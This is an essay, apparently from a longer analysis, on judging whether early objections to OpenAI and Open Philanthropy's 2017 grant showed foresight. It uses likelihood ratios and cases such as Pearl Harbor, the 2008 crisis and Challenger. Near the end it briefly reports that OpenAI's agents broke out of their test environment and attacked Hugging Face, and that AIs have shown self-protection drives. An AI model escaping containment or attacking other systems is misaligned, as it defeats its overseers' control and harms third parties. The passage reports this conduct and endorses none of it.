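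In May 2024, news reports revealed that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise it, and that those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI then said it would release most of them from the promise. The agreements cannot explain any silence in December 2015, when OpenAI had no former employees. But they would reduce the number of objections from insiders in later years, because people who signed could praise the company but not criticise it. They may also make some objections look more recent than they are. If a researcher formed a doubt in 2020 but felt free to mention it only in 2024, readers could reasonably suspect hindsight.

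Some people who said nothing were not hiding doubts. MIT Technology Review wrote the day after the launch that AI would need much more than deep learning to reach even "toddler-like levels of intelligence". People who believed this had little reason to argue about whether OpenAI should publish superintelligent AI. Counting their silence as suppressed criticism would overstate the number of objections.

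On LessWrong, some of OpenAI's defenders may have kept quiet too. Under Hoffman's post, someone working on AGI wrote from a shared anonymous account that their earlier posts under their real name had led to death threats from the forum's users. Another user suspected a hoax and asked for names and evidence, which the anonymous writer declined to provide. Whether or not the story was true, researchers who believed it might have avoided the discussion. Objections to OpenAI would then look more common on LessWrong than they were among people who worked on AI.

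## How much does a warning that came true prove?

The Hacker News thread about OpenAI's launch has 376 comments. If someone reads them all today and finds one that predicted what later went wrong, that comment shows that somebody foresaw the failure. Whether it also suggests that the failure was foreseeable depends on how likely such a comment was to turn up anyway.

A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a piece of evidence supports a claim. It is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the ratio by the odds one started with gives the new odds, so evidence with a ratio of 1 gives no reason to change one's mind. Someone who thought a claim as likely as not (odds of 1 to 1) and then finds evidence with a ratio of 4 should move to odds of 4 to 1, or 80 percent.

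### One match in 376 comments

A matching objection is a criticism from the time that predicted something like what later happened. Suppose each comment had a 3 percent chance of containing one if OpenAI's failure was foreseeable, because some readers would have noticed the evidence. If it was not foreseeable, the chance was 1 percent, from lucky guesses and general pessimism. Both figures are invented. Suppose also, for now, that the commenters did not influence each other.

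If each comment matches with probability *p*, the chance that none of *N* comments matches is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance of at least one match is therefore:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

In a thread of 376 comments, the chance of finding at least one matching warning is 99.999 percent if the failure was foreseeable and 97.7 percent if it was not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.02, because a search this long would almost always find a match. A reader who was 50 percent confident that the failure was foreseeable should move to 50.6 percent. A match in a shorter thread would be stronger evidence. The ratio is 1.5 for 100 comments and 2.7 for 10.

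Finding no match at all would be much more informative. On these assumptions, it would count against foreseeability by more than 2,000 to 1.

Counting every comment makes better use of the thread. Each match multiplies the odds of foreseeability by 3 (3 percent divided by 1 percent). Each comment without a match multiplies them by 0.97/0.99, or about 0.98, a small effect that adds up over hundreds of comments. If 11 comments match and 365 don't, the result is 3¹¹ × (0.97/0.99)³⁶⁵, or about 100 to 1 in favour of foreseeability. If only 4 of the 376 match, the result is about 25 to 1 against it.

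If the failure had been foreseeable, that second thread should have contained about 11 warnings, not four. A later writer could still quote those four real warnings and make the failure look obvious.

### Copying, vagueness and expertise

Real critics read each other. Hassabis and Hoffman both cited Alexander's essay, so the three men's warnings about the danger of publishing count as little more than one independent objection. If 7 of the 11 matching comments only repeated the other 4, removing the repeats would change the evidence from 100 to 1 in favour of foreseeability to about 21 to 1 against it.

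Repeated warnings probably still deserve some weight. Hassabis was an expert, and his choice to send Musk the essay is some evidence that its argument was good. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, a study of when an intelligence analyst should raise the alarm, also has the analyst consider whether signals are independent or correlated. Supporters copy each other too. If many people were relaxed about OpenAI because they trusted Musk, their hundreds of comments were not independent judgements that nothing was wrong.

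Vague objections are weaker evidence than specific ones. If a reader counts any comment that says OpenAI will end badly, the two rates might rise from 3 and 1 percent to 12 and 10 percent, because people complain about most new ventures. Each match would then multiply the odds by only 1.2 instead of 3.

Comments by informed people should count for more. Suppose ten experts wrote about the launch, and each had a 30 percent chance of objecting if the failure was foreseeable and a 5 percent chance if it was not. Three objections would favour foreseeability by about 25 to 1, while none would count against it by about 21 to 1. However, experts who knew OpenAI's staff had reasons to keep quiet. If those reasons lowered each expert's chance of publicly objecting to a foreseeable failure from 30 to 10 percent, the absence of objections would count against foreseeability by less than 2 to 1.

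The hardest figure to estimate is how often people would have raised an objection that matched the failure even if the failure had not been foreseeable. People who study surprise attacks, financial crises and accidents have argued about the same problem for longer.

### Pearl Harbor and warnings that always exist

Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 surprised the United States, even though American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes and usually predicted Japan's diplomatic moves. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter explained in *Pearl Harbor* (1962) that the signals pointing to the attack arrived among much more irrelevant or misleading information, which she called noise. An investigator who knows about the attack can collect the signals and leave out the noise, just as someone can quote the 4 matching comments and leave out the other 372.

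Even a signal that someone noticed could be hard to interpret. American officials misjudged how much risk Japan was willing to take. News of Pearl Harbor reached Manila nine or ten hours before Japanese aircraft struck there, but it did not make clear that the Philippines would be next.

Richard Betts, a scholar of intelligence, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that intelligence failures are inevitable. He blamed them mainly on the psychology of leaders, not on analysts missing the relevant data. According to Wirtz's summary in *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (2024), Betts proposed that accurate signals are always in the "pipeline" before a major failure. If that is true, finding an accurate warning after a surprise attack doesn't help investigators tell whether the leaders were careless or merely unlucky, because they would find one in either case (a likelihood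 ratio of 1).

This does not excuse the leaders. If Betts is right about their psychology, many of them had useful information and responded badly. Finding out requires examining how they treated the warning, because its existence doesn't show whether they responded badly.

Ikani (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, distinguishes between whether a warning was accurate and timely, whether it reached the right people, and whether they were receptive to it. Alexander's warning reached OpenAI's founders, and Sutskever accepted its reasoning but not its urgency. So the founders can't say they never received it, as a commander at Pearl Harbor might. Ikani also notes that research on warnings concentrates on isolated failures. That makes it hard to know how many similar warnings were not followed by an attack.

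### Who predicted the crash of 2008?

After the financial crisis of 2008, many officials said that nobody had seen it coming. Bezemer (2009), in *No One Saw This Coming*, set out to show that some people had. He was aware of what he called the "stopped clock syndrome". A stopped clock is right twice a day, and some commentators will be right by luck too. He therefore included only forecasters who:

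- explained how they had reached their conclusion;
- predicted a recession as well as a fall in property prices, and explained how one would lead to the other;
- had made the prediction themselves, in public;
- gave some indication of when it would happen.

Twelve people qualified. Bezemer left out Raghuram Rajan, an economist at the University of Chicago who warned in 2005 about incentives in deregulated financial markets, because Rajan didn't indicate when trouble might break out.

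Bezemer also tested whether the correct forecasters had just been lucky. He argued that people who guess at random will have all sorts of reasons, so correct forecasters who share a theory are more likely to have understood something. He found that the twelve forecasters worried about growing debt and paid attention to how it connected the financial system to the rest of the economy.

The main objection is that he started from the crisis and looked back for people who had predicted it. His rules exclude vague predictions but don't count equally specific ones that failed. To test the theory, he would have had to find everyone who used it, including those who predicted crises that never came. Some of the twelve had long been pessimistic. In 2001, Kurt Richebächer, who wrote an investment newsletter, was already predicting a deep recession. In 2013, a reader commenting on IEA's *The paradox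 of prediction* asked whether anybody had sorted advance predictions by school of economics and compared them with what happened, which would be equivalent to counting every comment in the thread.

The number of people who "predicted the crisis" also depends on what counts as the crisis. The economist Noah Smith, in *What does it mean to have "predicted the crisis"?* (2013), distinguished the fall in American house prices, the collapse of the financial industry, and the deep recession and long stagnation that followed. Someone could predict one of these and miss the others. In *Who Predicted The Crisis-Redux* (EconoSpeak, 2013), the economist Barkley Rosser compared Bezemer's list with Smith's conditions and found nobody who clearly met them all. By Smith's account, Nouriel Roubini, one of the twelve, was right about the recession but had expected a dollar crash to help cause it, and the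 dollar rose instead.

Other lists of people who foresaw the crisis differ too. The Levy Institute paper *Who are these guys?* compares a columnist's five "prescients" with the three winners of an award for warning of the crisis. Only Roubini appears on both lists. Rajan, whom Bezemer rejected, is among the columnist's five.

Even a single forecaster can be hard to grade. Steve Keen, an Australian economist, won that award and also made Bezemer's list. Smith accepted that Keen had warned in 2005 of a global recession. But Keen had also predicted a collapse in Australian house prices that had not happened by 2013, and had lost a bet over it. Smith concluded that one correct prediction out of two was no better than a coin toss and conveyed no information.

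That was too harsh, because crises are rare. If one begins in only 10 percent of years, a forecaster whose warnings come true half the time is very useful. Each warning raises the chance of a crisis from 10 to 50 percent, a likelihood ratio of 9. The better criticism of Keen's record is that two predictions are too few to establish a success rate. Smith also cited a report that Keen was predicting an imminent global recession as early as 1995, which would mean more than one false alarm.

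Keen defended himself in the comments on Fabius Maximus' *Looking back at claims to have predicted the Great Recession* (2014). He said someone who expects a serious crisis soon will warn people through the media, not wait for an academic journal. He gave several examples, including a December 2006 interview in which he said Australia would be in recession before it reversed its rising debt. The blogger replied that general warnings about debt had been "common as dirt", and that Keen had not described the collapse of the banks.

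Searching for warnings after the outcome is known also hides a forecaster's mistakes. Econlib lists several of Roubini's from just after the crash. In January 2009, for example, he predicted that oil would stay below $40 a barrel all year, but it ended the year near $80.

De Scheemaekere, Oosterlinck and Szafarz (2014), in *Issues in Identifying Economic Crises*, find that economists' research also tends to leave out crises that countries narrowly avoided. They compare this to studying a disease without asking why some people never catch it. Writers on OpenAI make a similar omission if they collect objections to ventures that went wrong without checking what critics said about those that went well.

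### The engineers who opposed the Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, learned that Challenger would launch the next morning in freezing weather. That evening they recommended against it. NASA launched anyway, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven people aboard.

Testimony to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident shows how specific the engineers' warning was. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between sections of each booster and had to move into place within a fraction of a second of ignition. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, argued that cold would make the rubber harder and the grease around it thicker, so the first ring would seal too slowly. Hot gas could then get past it, and the backup ring might not seal either.

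He also had evidence. After the coldest previous launch, in January 1985, he had found jet-black grease between the rings, which showed that gas had leaked through. The rings on that flight had been at 53°F, so the engineers recommended not launching below that temperature. The forecast for launch time was about 26°F.

When NASA asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he had no data to do it with. Someone pointed out that gas had also leaked on a flight at 75°F. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, later told the Commission that the data were "not totally conclusive", but that some of them pointed in the wrong direction and the launch would be far outside their experience.

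The Commission later made two plots of the flights, one showing only those with O-ring damage and the other showing all of them. Temperature looked unimportant in the first plot because damage had occurred in both cold and warm weather. The second plot made the danger of cold much clearer because it showed that nearly all the undamaged flights had launched in warm weather. In a long thread, the comments without a match are informative in the same way as the undamaged flights.

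After NASA officials objected to the recommendation, Thiokol's managers discussed it among themselves. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund then changed his mind. He testified that Thiokol usually had to show that a launch was safe, but that evening it had tried to prove that the booster would fail, and couldn't. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, pointed out that this was impossible to prove, because five of the seals had held.

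Boisjoly objected to this launch specifically, because of the cold. He had been comfortable with flying in normal conditions. He had also warned about the joint in an earlier memo, reproduced by the Online Ethics Center, in which he feared losing a flight "along with all the launch pad facilities". The launch pad survived, so even this unusually good warning was wrong in one detail.

The Commission concluded that the officials who made the final decision didn't know about the engineers' recommendation and would probably not have launched if they had. In Ikani's terms, the warning was accurate and timely but did not reach the right people.

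People also know about Boisjoly because of how the flight ended. Another contractor, Rockwell, thought the same launch was unsafe because of ice on the pad. If ice had damaged the shuttle, people might now remember Rockwell's warning and regard the concern about O-rings as inconclusive. But contractors' warnings before a single launch are a much smaller set to search than everything people have written about OpenAI, so a match among them is stronger evidence.

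### What gives an old objection weight?

These cases suggest six questions to ask about an old objection:

- Did the critic describe a mechanism that other people could check, as Boisjoly did with the O-rings?
- Did the critic say how probable the harm was? A rough indication is enough, because decision-makers need to compare the risk with the benefits.
- Did the objection come before the decision, and did it give a date by which the harm should appear? An objection made after the decision can show what the evidence was, but the decision-makers could not have acted on it.
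- Did the critic reach the conclusion independently?
- Was there a usable alternative, such as waiting for warmer weather?
- Does the same search, applied to bets that succeeded, find fewer objections of this kind?

The table applies the first five questions to the main objections to OpenAI and Anthropic. The last question has no column because it concerns the search rather than the individual critic.

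| Objection | Mechanism | Probability | Date | Independence | Alternative | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander on openness, 2015 | Detailed | Expected a very fast jump in ability, no figure | Six days after the launch; no deadline | Drew on Bostrom | Withhold dangerous results | Substantial on openness, none on the commercial turn |
| Digital Civil Society Lab on nonprofits, 2015 | None | None | Within weeks of the launch; no deadline | Apparently independent | None | Slight, despite a close match |
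| MIRI on racing, 2016 | Brief | Called the risk serious, no figure | Five months before the grant; no deadline | Had links to the 2013 model | Encourage laboratories to collaborate | Moderate, mainly on the grant |
| Hoffman on racing, 2017 | Detailed | Less likely than not | Soon after the grant; no deadline | Partly from Alexander | None set out | Moderate as a reason for concern, slight as a forecast |
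| Hoffman on the board seat, 2017 | Clear | Fairly firm | Soon after the grant; about a year | Mostly his own | Open Philanthropy funds its own research | Unclear without evidence of the effect on recruits |
| Yudkowsky on OpenAI's launch, 2021 | Loss of cooperation | Very high | Almost six years after the launch | Co-founded MIRI | None | Slight for decisions in 2015 or 2017 |
| Dai on Anthropic, 2021 | Doubted the leaders' caution | None | Refused to invest in 2021, explained in 2023 | His own judgement | Decline to invest | Moderate as a sign of sincere doubt, slight as a forecast |
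| Plea not to release Claude, 2023 | One sentence | None | Before the release, but during the race | Unclear | Keep Claude private | Slight |

None of these objections had evidence nearly as strong as the engineers' warning about Challenger. Boisjoly had inspected hardware from earlier flights, whereas critics of OpenAI in 2015 had no dangerous AI to examine. They relied on analogies and on models with invented numbers. Critics had to do this when writing about superintelligence, but they had less need to when writing about money. Someone who doubted that a nonprofit structure would be enough could have studied other nonprofits that needed a lot of capital, but the Digital Civil Society Lab's short comment cited no such cases.

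How closely an objection matches later events is a poor guide to how much it proves. The Lab's comment fits OpenAI's history better than Alexander's essay does, but it would have fit almost any nonprofit that got into trouble. MIRI's short answer counts more against Open Philanthropy's grant than Hoffman's longer essay does, because it was public before Open Philanthropy decided to make the grant. It is weaker evidence about OpenAI's launch, which had already happened.

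MIRI, Yudkowsky and Hoffman moved in the same circles, so their warnings about racing amount to fewer independent warnings than they seem to. Their agreement may show that the argument persuaded people who knew it well, but it doesn't show that each of them noticed the danger separately.

Applying the same search to successful bets would require a list of comparable bets, and the choice of list could change the answer. De Scheemaekere and colleagues give the example of Jack, who has won 2 of 10 chess games and 6 of 10 tennis matches against his friend Jill. When they try a new board game, his record suggests a 40 percent chance of winning if all games count, but 20 percent if only board games do. Similarly, OpenAI could be compared with nonprofits, technology start-ups or AI laboratories. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, is still a nonprofit. If people warned in its early years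 that its structure would not last, the same warning about OpenAI deserves less credit.

Warnings about a race are best tested by comparing OpenAI and Anthropic with other AI laboratories. A researcher could list every laboratory that opened between 2010 and 2021, collect what people wrote about each in its first month, and record the objections before checking what the laboratory later did. Even a handful of old comments would be good evidence of foresight if critics predicted a race mainly for the few laboratories that later made their rivals hurry. But if critics predicted one for nearly every laboratory, the warning would be weak evidence about OpenAI or Anthropic in particular.

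## Should critics who were right be trusted more, and decision-makers less?

In 2024, Stephen Fowler argued on LessWrong that anyone involved in recommending Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI "shouldn't be allowed anywhere near AI Safety decision making in the future". He named Karnofsky, who took the board seat, and Paul Christiano, one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. He also wanted objective outsiders to re-examine every major decision these people had taken part in.

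Fowler's first premise was that it was becoming clear OpenAI was not giving safety enough priority over making AI more capable. His second was that this was the default outcome, because companies and individuals rarely turn down huge profits and power. His third was that decision-makers who face no consequences for terrible decisions have no "skin in the game". He said he knew nothing about Open Philanthropy's internal workings.

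### A bad decision, or a reasonable one that went badly?

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that OpenAI's faults did not make the grant a mistake, because the grant was mainly meant to influence OpenAI, not to speed it up. He argued that Fowler could blame everyone involved only if the grant was very obviously bad when it was made, and that Fowler hadn't come close to showing that.

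Fowler's further reasons were that the board had failed to remove Altman, the grant had made OpenAI look safer than it was, and the relationship had led people to take jobs there. He also thought the money had mattered. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its expenses, so its total spending was about $32 million. Open Philanthropy's $10 million a year would have covered nearly a third of that. Hoffman's comparison with the donors' $1 billion in pledges is better only if OpenAI could draw on the pledges whenever it liked. Fowler also estimated that $30 million could have run an organisation like MIRI for about ten years at MIRI's 2017 budget.

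Shlegeris pointed out in reply that prediction markets had given Altman a substantial chance of staying away after the board dismissed him. If he had, Fowler would probably not have called the grant's effect on governance underwhelming. This changed Fowler's mind slightly, though he thought Open Philanthropy had known far more about OpenAI than the average trader. The market prices make it hard to use Altman's return as proof that the board seat was always useless, but they don't show that it was worth buying in 2017.

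Opinions of the grant had already been changing with the news, although Open Philanthropy's decision and its reasons for it had not changed. In July 2023, OpenAI promised to spend a fifth of the computing power it had secured on alignment, and a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum concluded that the grant seemed to have succeeded. On 18 November, the day after the board dismissed Altman, someone in the same discussion still thought the grant was a good bet, but feared that Altman would return and remove the safety-focused directors. Within days he was back and most of the board had gone.

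One participant in the 2024 dispute thought the real mistake came later. Karnofsky gave up his board seat in 2021 because his wife had helped found Anthropic, and Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board. By this participant's count, about half the board cared about AI safety at the start of 2023, and none of it did a year later. If the seat was so valuable, Open Philanthropy and its allies should have worked harder to keep it. That would be a criticism of how they managed the bet, so it would not apply to an adviser who only recommended making it.

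Fowler's claim about the default outcome also needed an estimate of how often one or two directors can restrain an organisation like OpenAI, and he had only a general rule about human ambition. Someone pointed out that OpenAI was still a nonprofit in 2017, and others replied, correctly, that nonprofits can pursue wealth and power too. But the likelihood that OpenAI would chase money doesn't settle whether to seek a seat on its board, because strong commercial temptation made a watchful director more necessary and also less likely to succeed. A commenter on *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*, discussing OpenAI's decision to work with Microsoft, observed that "what was predictable?" is not easy to turn into something measurable.

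### Who had said so at the time?

Another commenter proposed a simpler test, arguing that if OpenAI's conduct was the default outcome, people should have said so at the time. If everyone had disagreed, there would be nobody with a better record to put in charge.

This commenter was new to the field in 2017 and assumed that more experienced people had subtle reasons for the grant. The commenter concluded that everyone should voice their opinions often, so that they can later say they were right all along. That would help correct for deference, but if people object to everything just to have it on record, a correct objection will be weak evidence of foresight. Attaching a probability to each objection would avoid this problem, because wrong objections would count against the critic.

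Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had passed the test. He wrote that he had publicly opposed the "inside game" (trying to make AI laboratories safer by working with or within them) since 2018, and had predicted that the laboratories' incentives would make it fail and that conflicts of interest would do a lot of damage. He thought many of those involved should lose their jobs. He offered to look up his old comments, and was confident that almost anyone he had dealt with at the laboratories would confirm his account.

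A comment Habryka wrote on 30 April 2022 supports part of this. Under *There are currently more than 100 open EA-aligned tech jobs*, a list of openings for effective altruists, he asked people not to work at laboratories trying to build AGI, such as OpenAI and DeepMind. He wrote that "few jobs" caused as much harm, and that he had heard only negative things about attempts by staff outside the safety teams to make these companies safer. He made an exception for DeepMind's safety team. He stated this view and gave a reason for it seven months before ChatGPT's release and long before the 2024 dispute.

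But April 2022 is four years after the date he gave, and by then much of OpenAI's safety team had left for Anthropic. Former colleagues may well remember his opposition correctly, but after six years, memories of who said what are open to the distortion that Fischhoff measured. Even a comment from 2018 would have come a year too late for Open Philanthropy to consider before making the grant.

Informed people also defended the grant early on. In a forum discussion about Open Philanthropy's funding of AI research, someone with ties to the organisation, speaking personally, called the grant "a pretty good idea". They said this despite being critical of deep learning, OpenAI's approach, and they thought the published explanation for the grant did not reflect well on Open Philanthropy. Shlegeris still thought in 2024 that trying the inside game had been worthwhile, and offered to debate Habryka.

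### How did the leaders treat people who disagreed?

One commenter would judge leaders by how they dealt with opposing views. On this view, a leader who says "this is a tough call", acknowledges the objections and turns out to be wrong can reasonably stay, but one whose attitude was "listen to me, I know better than you, go away" should not. The commenter added that if opponents were too quiet to need silencing, the opponents were partly to blame for the mistake, because the problem can't have been very obvious to anyone.

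This is a better test than the outcome because people can apply it before they know how a decision turns out. But it is hard to apply to the 2017 grant. Open Philanthropy described its public explanation as a summary that the grant's investigator had reviewed but not written, so the page doesn't show how Karnofsky or his advisers answered anyone who disagreed with them.

Critics in the thread did cite a later episode. In 2022, someone raised OpenAI's non-disparagement agreements with Karnofsky, who replied that he didn't know whether the company used them and hadn't signed one himself. The critics thought he could have asked his contacts there. He had left the board by then, but he had served on it for several years, and a few questions might have exposed the agreements two years before journalists did. This suggests he wasn't curious enough, which is a real fault in an overseer, but not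 that he silenced anybody.

In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), Yudkowsky made the more serious charge that Open Philanthropy and the effective altruists around Oxford were badly wrong about when AI would arrive and how likely it was to end in ruin. He said their views determined what got funded, and that they promoted these views "at the expense of saner beliefs". His main example was a 2020 estimate by Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, which put the median date for AGI about 30 years away. He recalled that leaders who disagreed with it mostly expected AGI to take even longer.

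The estimate now looks much too slow, but Cotra published it as a draft with her reasoning and asked for comments. When Yudkowsky attacked its method at length in 2021, Karnofsky answered him in public. This openness fits the commenter's description of a good leader. A funder's opinion can still crowd out others without anyone suppressing them, because people who need the funder's money have a reason to agree. To show that this happened, Yudkowsky would need examples of researchers who lost funding, or never applied, because they expected AI sooner.

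### Would punishing bad bets lead to better ones?

Fowler wanted consequences partly as an incentive. One commenter replied that the decision-makers already believed their own lives depended on getting AI right. Another doubted that anyone in 2017 would have been deterred by the thought of a loosely connected field excluding them seven years later, though someone answered that people often worry about their professional reputations over that long a period.

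The main objection was that punishing failures would make funders timid. Hardly anyone notices when a funder fails to make a good grant, but people do notice when a grant goes wrong, so funders who want to keep their jobs will choose safe projects over unusual ones. The commenter who made this argument thought Open Philanthropy was already too cautious. They suggested being lenient toward funders who waste money on a long shot and strict toward those who pay for something with a clear, large risk of harm. This is close to the standard Karnofsky set for himself on the Dwarkesh Podcast, and applying it again requires deciding whether the harm was clear in 2017.

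Others worried that blame would make it harder to learn what had happened. One commenter compared Fowler's proposal to scapegoating and quoted Google's guide to investigating failures in its computer systems. Google's engineers assume that everyone meant well and acted on the information they had, because people who expect blame will hide what went wrong. The commenter argued that an inquiry into the grant would likewise need the cooperation of the people who made it. They also warned that a difficult field that removes its leaders after every mistake will always have inexperienced ones.

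Someone replied that Google's practice works because the engineers have a boss. Google can forgive an engineer and still move that person to another job, whereas it wasn't clear to whom Karnofsky and Christiano were accountable. This is a good objection, because a no-blame inquiry needs somebody with the power to hold one, and Open Philanthropy's main funder had already reviewed the grant and defended it. A forum user also recalled Cotra mentioning that the board seat had led to positive changes that she couldn't describe because of a confidentiality agreement. An inquiry that got those details released would probably tell people more about the grant than removing anyone would.

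*Please don't criticize EAs who "sell out" to OpenAI and Anthropic*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that because nobody knows which safety strategy will work, people may criticise a laboratory's strategy but shouldn't judge those who work there. That is reasonable for a junior engineer, but it goes too far if it also covers the few people who choose the strategy, because others need to assess their judgement.

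### What does one correct prediction say about a forecaster?

Replacing the decision-makers with their critics would help only if the critics have better judgement. One correct warning is weaker evidence that they do than it appears, and a correct warning of something extreme can even be evidence that they don't.

Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang (2010), in *Predicting the Next Big Thing*, studied economists' predictions in a regular Wall Street Journal survey between July 2002 and July 2005. They counted an outcome as extreme if it was at least 20 percent above or below the average forecast. Economists who were better at predicting extreme outcomes tended to be less accurate overall. The economist who made the largest number of correct extreme predictions had by far the worst record in the survey.

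An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a crisis occurs in 5 years out of 100. A careful economist predicts a crisis four times and is right twice. A gloomy one predicts a crisis in 60 of the years, without regard to the evidence, and catches 3 of the 5. After any given crisis, the gloomy economist is more likely to have predicted it. But a crisis occurs in 50 percent of the years the careful economist warns about and in only 5 percent (3 of 60) of the years the gloomy one does, which is the same as the rate across all 100 years.

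People who worry about AI can object that missing a catastrophe is much worse than raising a false alarm. If it is 100 times worse, relying on the careful economist leads to 302 units of harm (three missed crises and two false alarms), relying on the gloomy one leads to 257, and taking precautions every year leads to only 95. When the stakes are this high, the sensible policy is to take precautions all the time, and that conclusion doesn't depend on the gloomy economist's record. A critic of AI laboratories can likewise be right that everyone should take more care without being a good judge of which laboratory will go wrong.

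Still, forecasting involves some skill. The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran a team in a forecasting tournament funded by an American intelligence research agency. Over four years, thousands of volunteers gave probabilities for nearly 500 questions about world events. Each year the team named the most accurate 2 percent "superforecasters". Tetlock and Dan Gardner report in *Superforecasting* (2015) that about 70 percent of them kept that status the following year, whereas only about 2 percent would have kept it if accuracy were pure chance.

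The two findings are compatible. Denrell and Fang warn against choosing people by their most striking success, whereas Tetlock's team scored everyone on many questions, including dull ones, so lucky guesses largely cancelled out.

Tetlock's questions mostly had answers within a year, though, and in his earlier research experts' accuracy fell toward chance when they looked five years ahead. Skill at forecasting other subjects may not carry over to AI either. In a 2022 tournament that Tetlock helped to run, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. A good record of predicting elections is therefore not enough reason for funders to hand someone decisions about AI laboratories.

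The same caution applies to trusting decision-makers less. Suppose good grantmakers do harm with one risky grant in ten, and poor ones with two in ten. Someone who was 50 percent sure a grantmaker was poor should become 67 percent sure after one harmful grant, and 89 percent sure after three in a row. If the OpenAI grant did harm, that is a reason to look closely at Open Philanthropy's other decisions, but not enough reason to exclude everyone involved.

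### Grading a critic's whole record

People have examined Yudkowsky's record more than any other critic's. In 2022, when Yudkowsky was telling readers that AI would almost certainly kill everyone, AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel published *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*. Garfinkel thought that many people were giving Yudkowsky's estimates too much weight, and that Yudkowsky's record of dramatic predictions was mixed at best. The first three rows below come from that review.

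| Yudkowsky's prediction | Date | What had happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and by default cause human extinction | 1999 | Wrong |
| His own small team would build AI beyond human ability between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | 2001 | Wrong |
| One small project could leap far ahead of the world without much computing power | 2008 | Wrong so far: progress came from many laboratories and vast computing power |
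| At least a 16 percent chance of AI winning Mathematical Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2021 | It happened; Christiano had said 8 percent |
| OpenAI's launch had ruined humanity's chances | 2021 | Impossible to grade yet |

Some readers replied that Garfinkel had listed Yudkowsky's failures but not his successes, such as taking the dangers of AI seriously years before most researchers did. They also objected that the oldest examples dated from when he was about 20, and he had long since disowned what he wrote before 2002. Garfinkel had acknowledged Yudkowsky's age. The complaint about selection is fair, because a list of one person's errors is selective in the same way as a list of critics' correct warnings.

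The Olympiad forecast shows why both kinds of entry are needed. Yudkowsky gave the outcome twice the probability Christiano did, so the result should double the odds that he understood this question better. But neither man expected that outcome, and this was only one question. It was also about how fast AI would improve, not whether founding OpenAI was a mistake.

Luke Muehlhauser, who knew both sides from running MIRI and then joining Open Philanthropy, tried a broader approach in 2026. After OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, he wondered how far the early AI safety community had foreseen such events. He asked Anthropic's Claude how accurate each of four documents written before 2015 was, and which claims were most clearly false or overconfident.

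By his summary, a 2006 paper by Yudkowsky and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* described the problem mostly correctly but were mostly wrong about the technology. A 2008 paper by Steve Omohundro argued that AIs with very different goals would share certain drives, such as self-protection. Researchers have since observed some of these drives, in systems unlike the ones he expected. The last document was a 2013 conversation between Muehlhauser, Yudkowsky, Karnofsky, Dario Amodei and the researcher Jacob Steinhardt. Claude's main conclusion was that Yudkowsky was "simultaneously the most wrong and the most prescient person in the room".

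If that is right, trust should depend on the question. A funder could take Yudkowsky's list of possible dangers seriously while giving much less weight to his views on what kind of AI would appear and when.

Muehlhauser had the model check its own findings but did not vet them himself. He also chose well-known documents, just after an event that made their authors look good. Phrases such as "the shape of the problem" are easy to grade generously, especially when the outcome is already known. The model, Claude, was also grading a conversation that included Amodei, the chief executive of the company that makes it.

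The 2013 conversation would still be a good place for human graders to start, because Karnofsky, Amodei and Yudkowsky were discussing the same questions two years before OpenAI existed.
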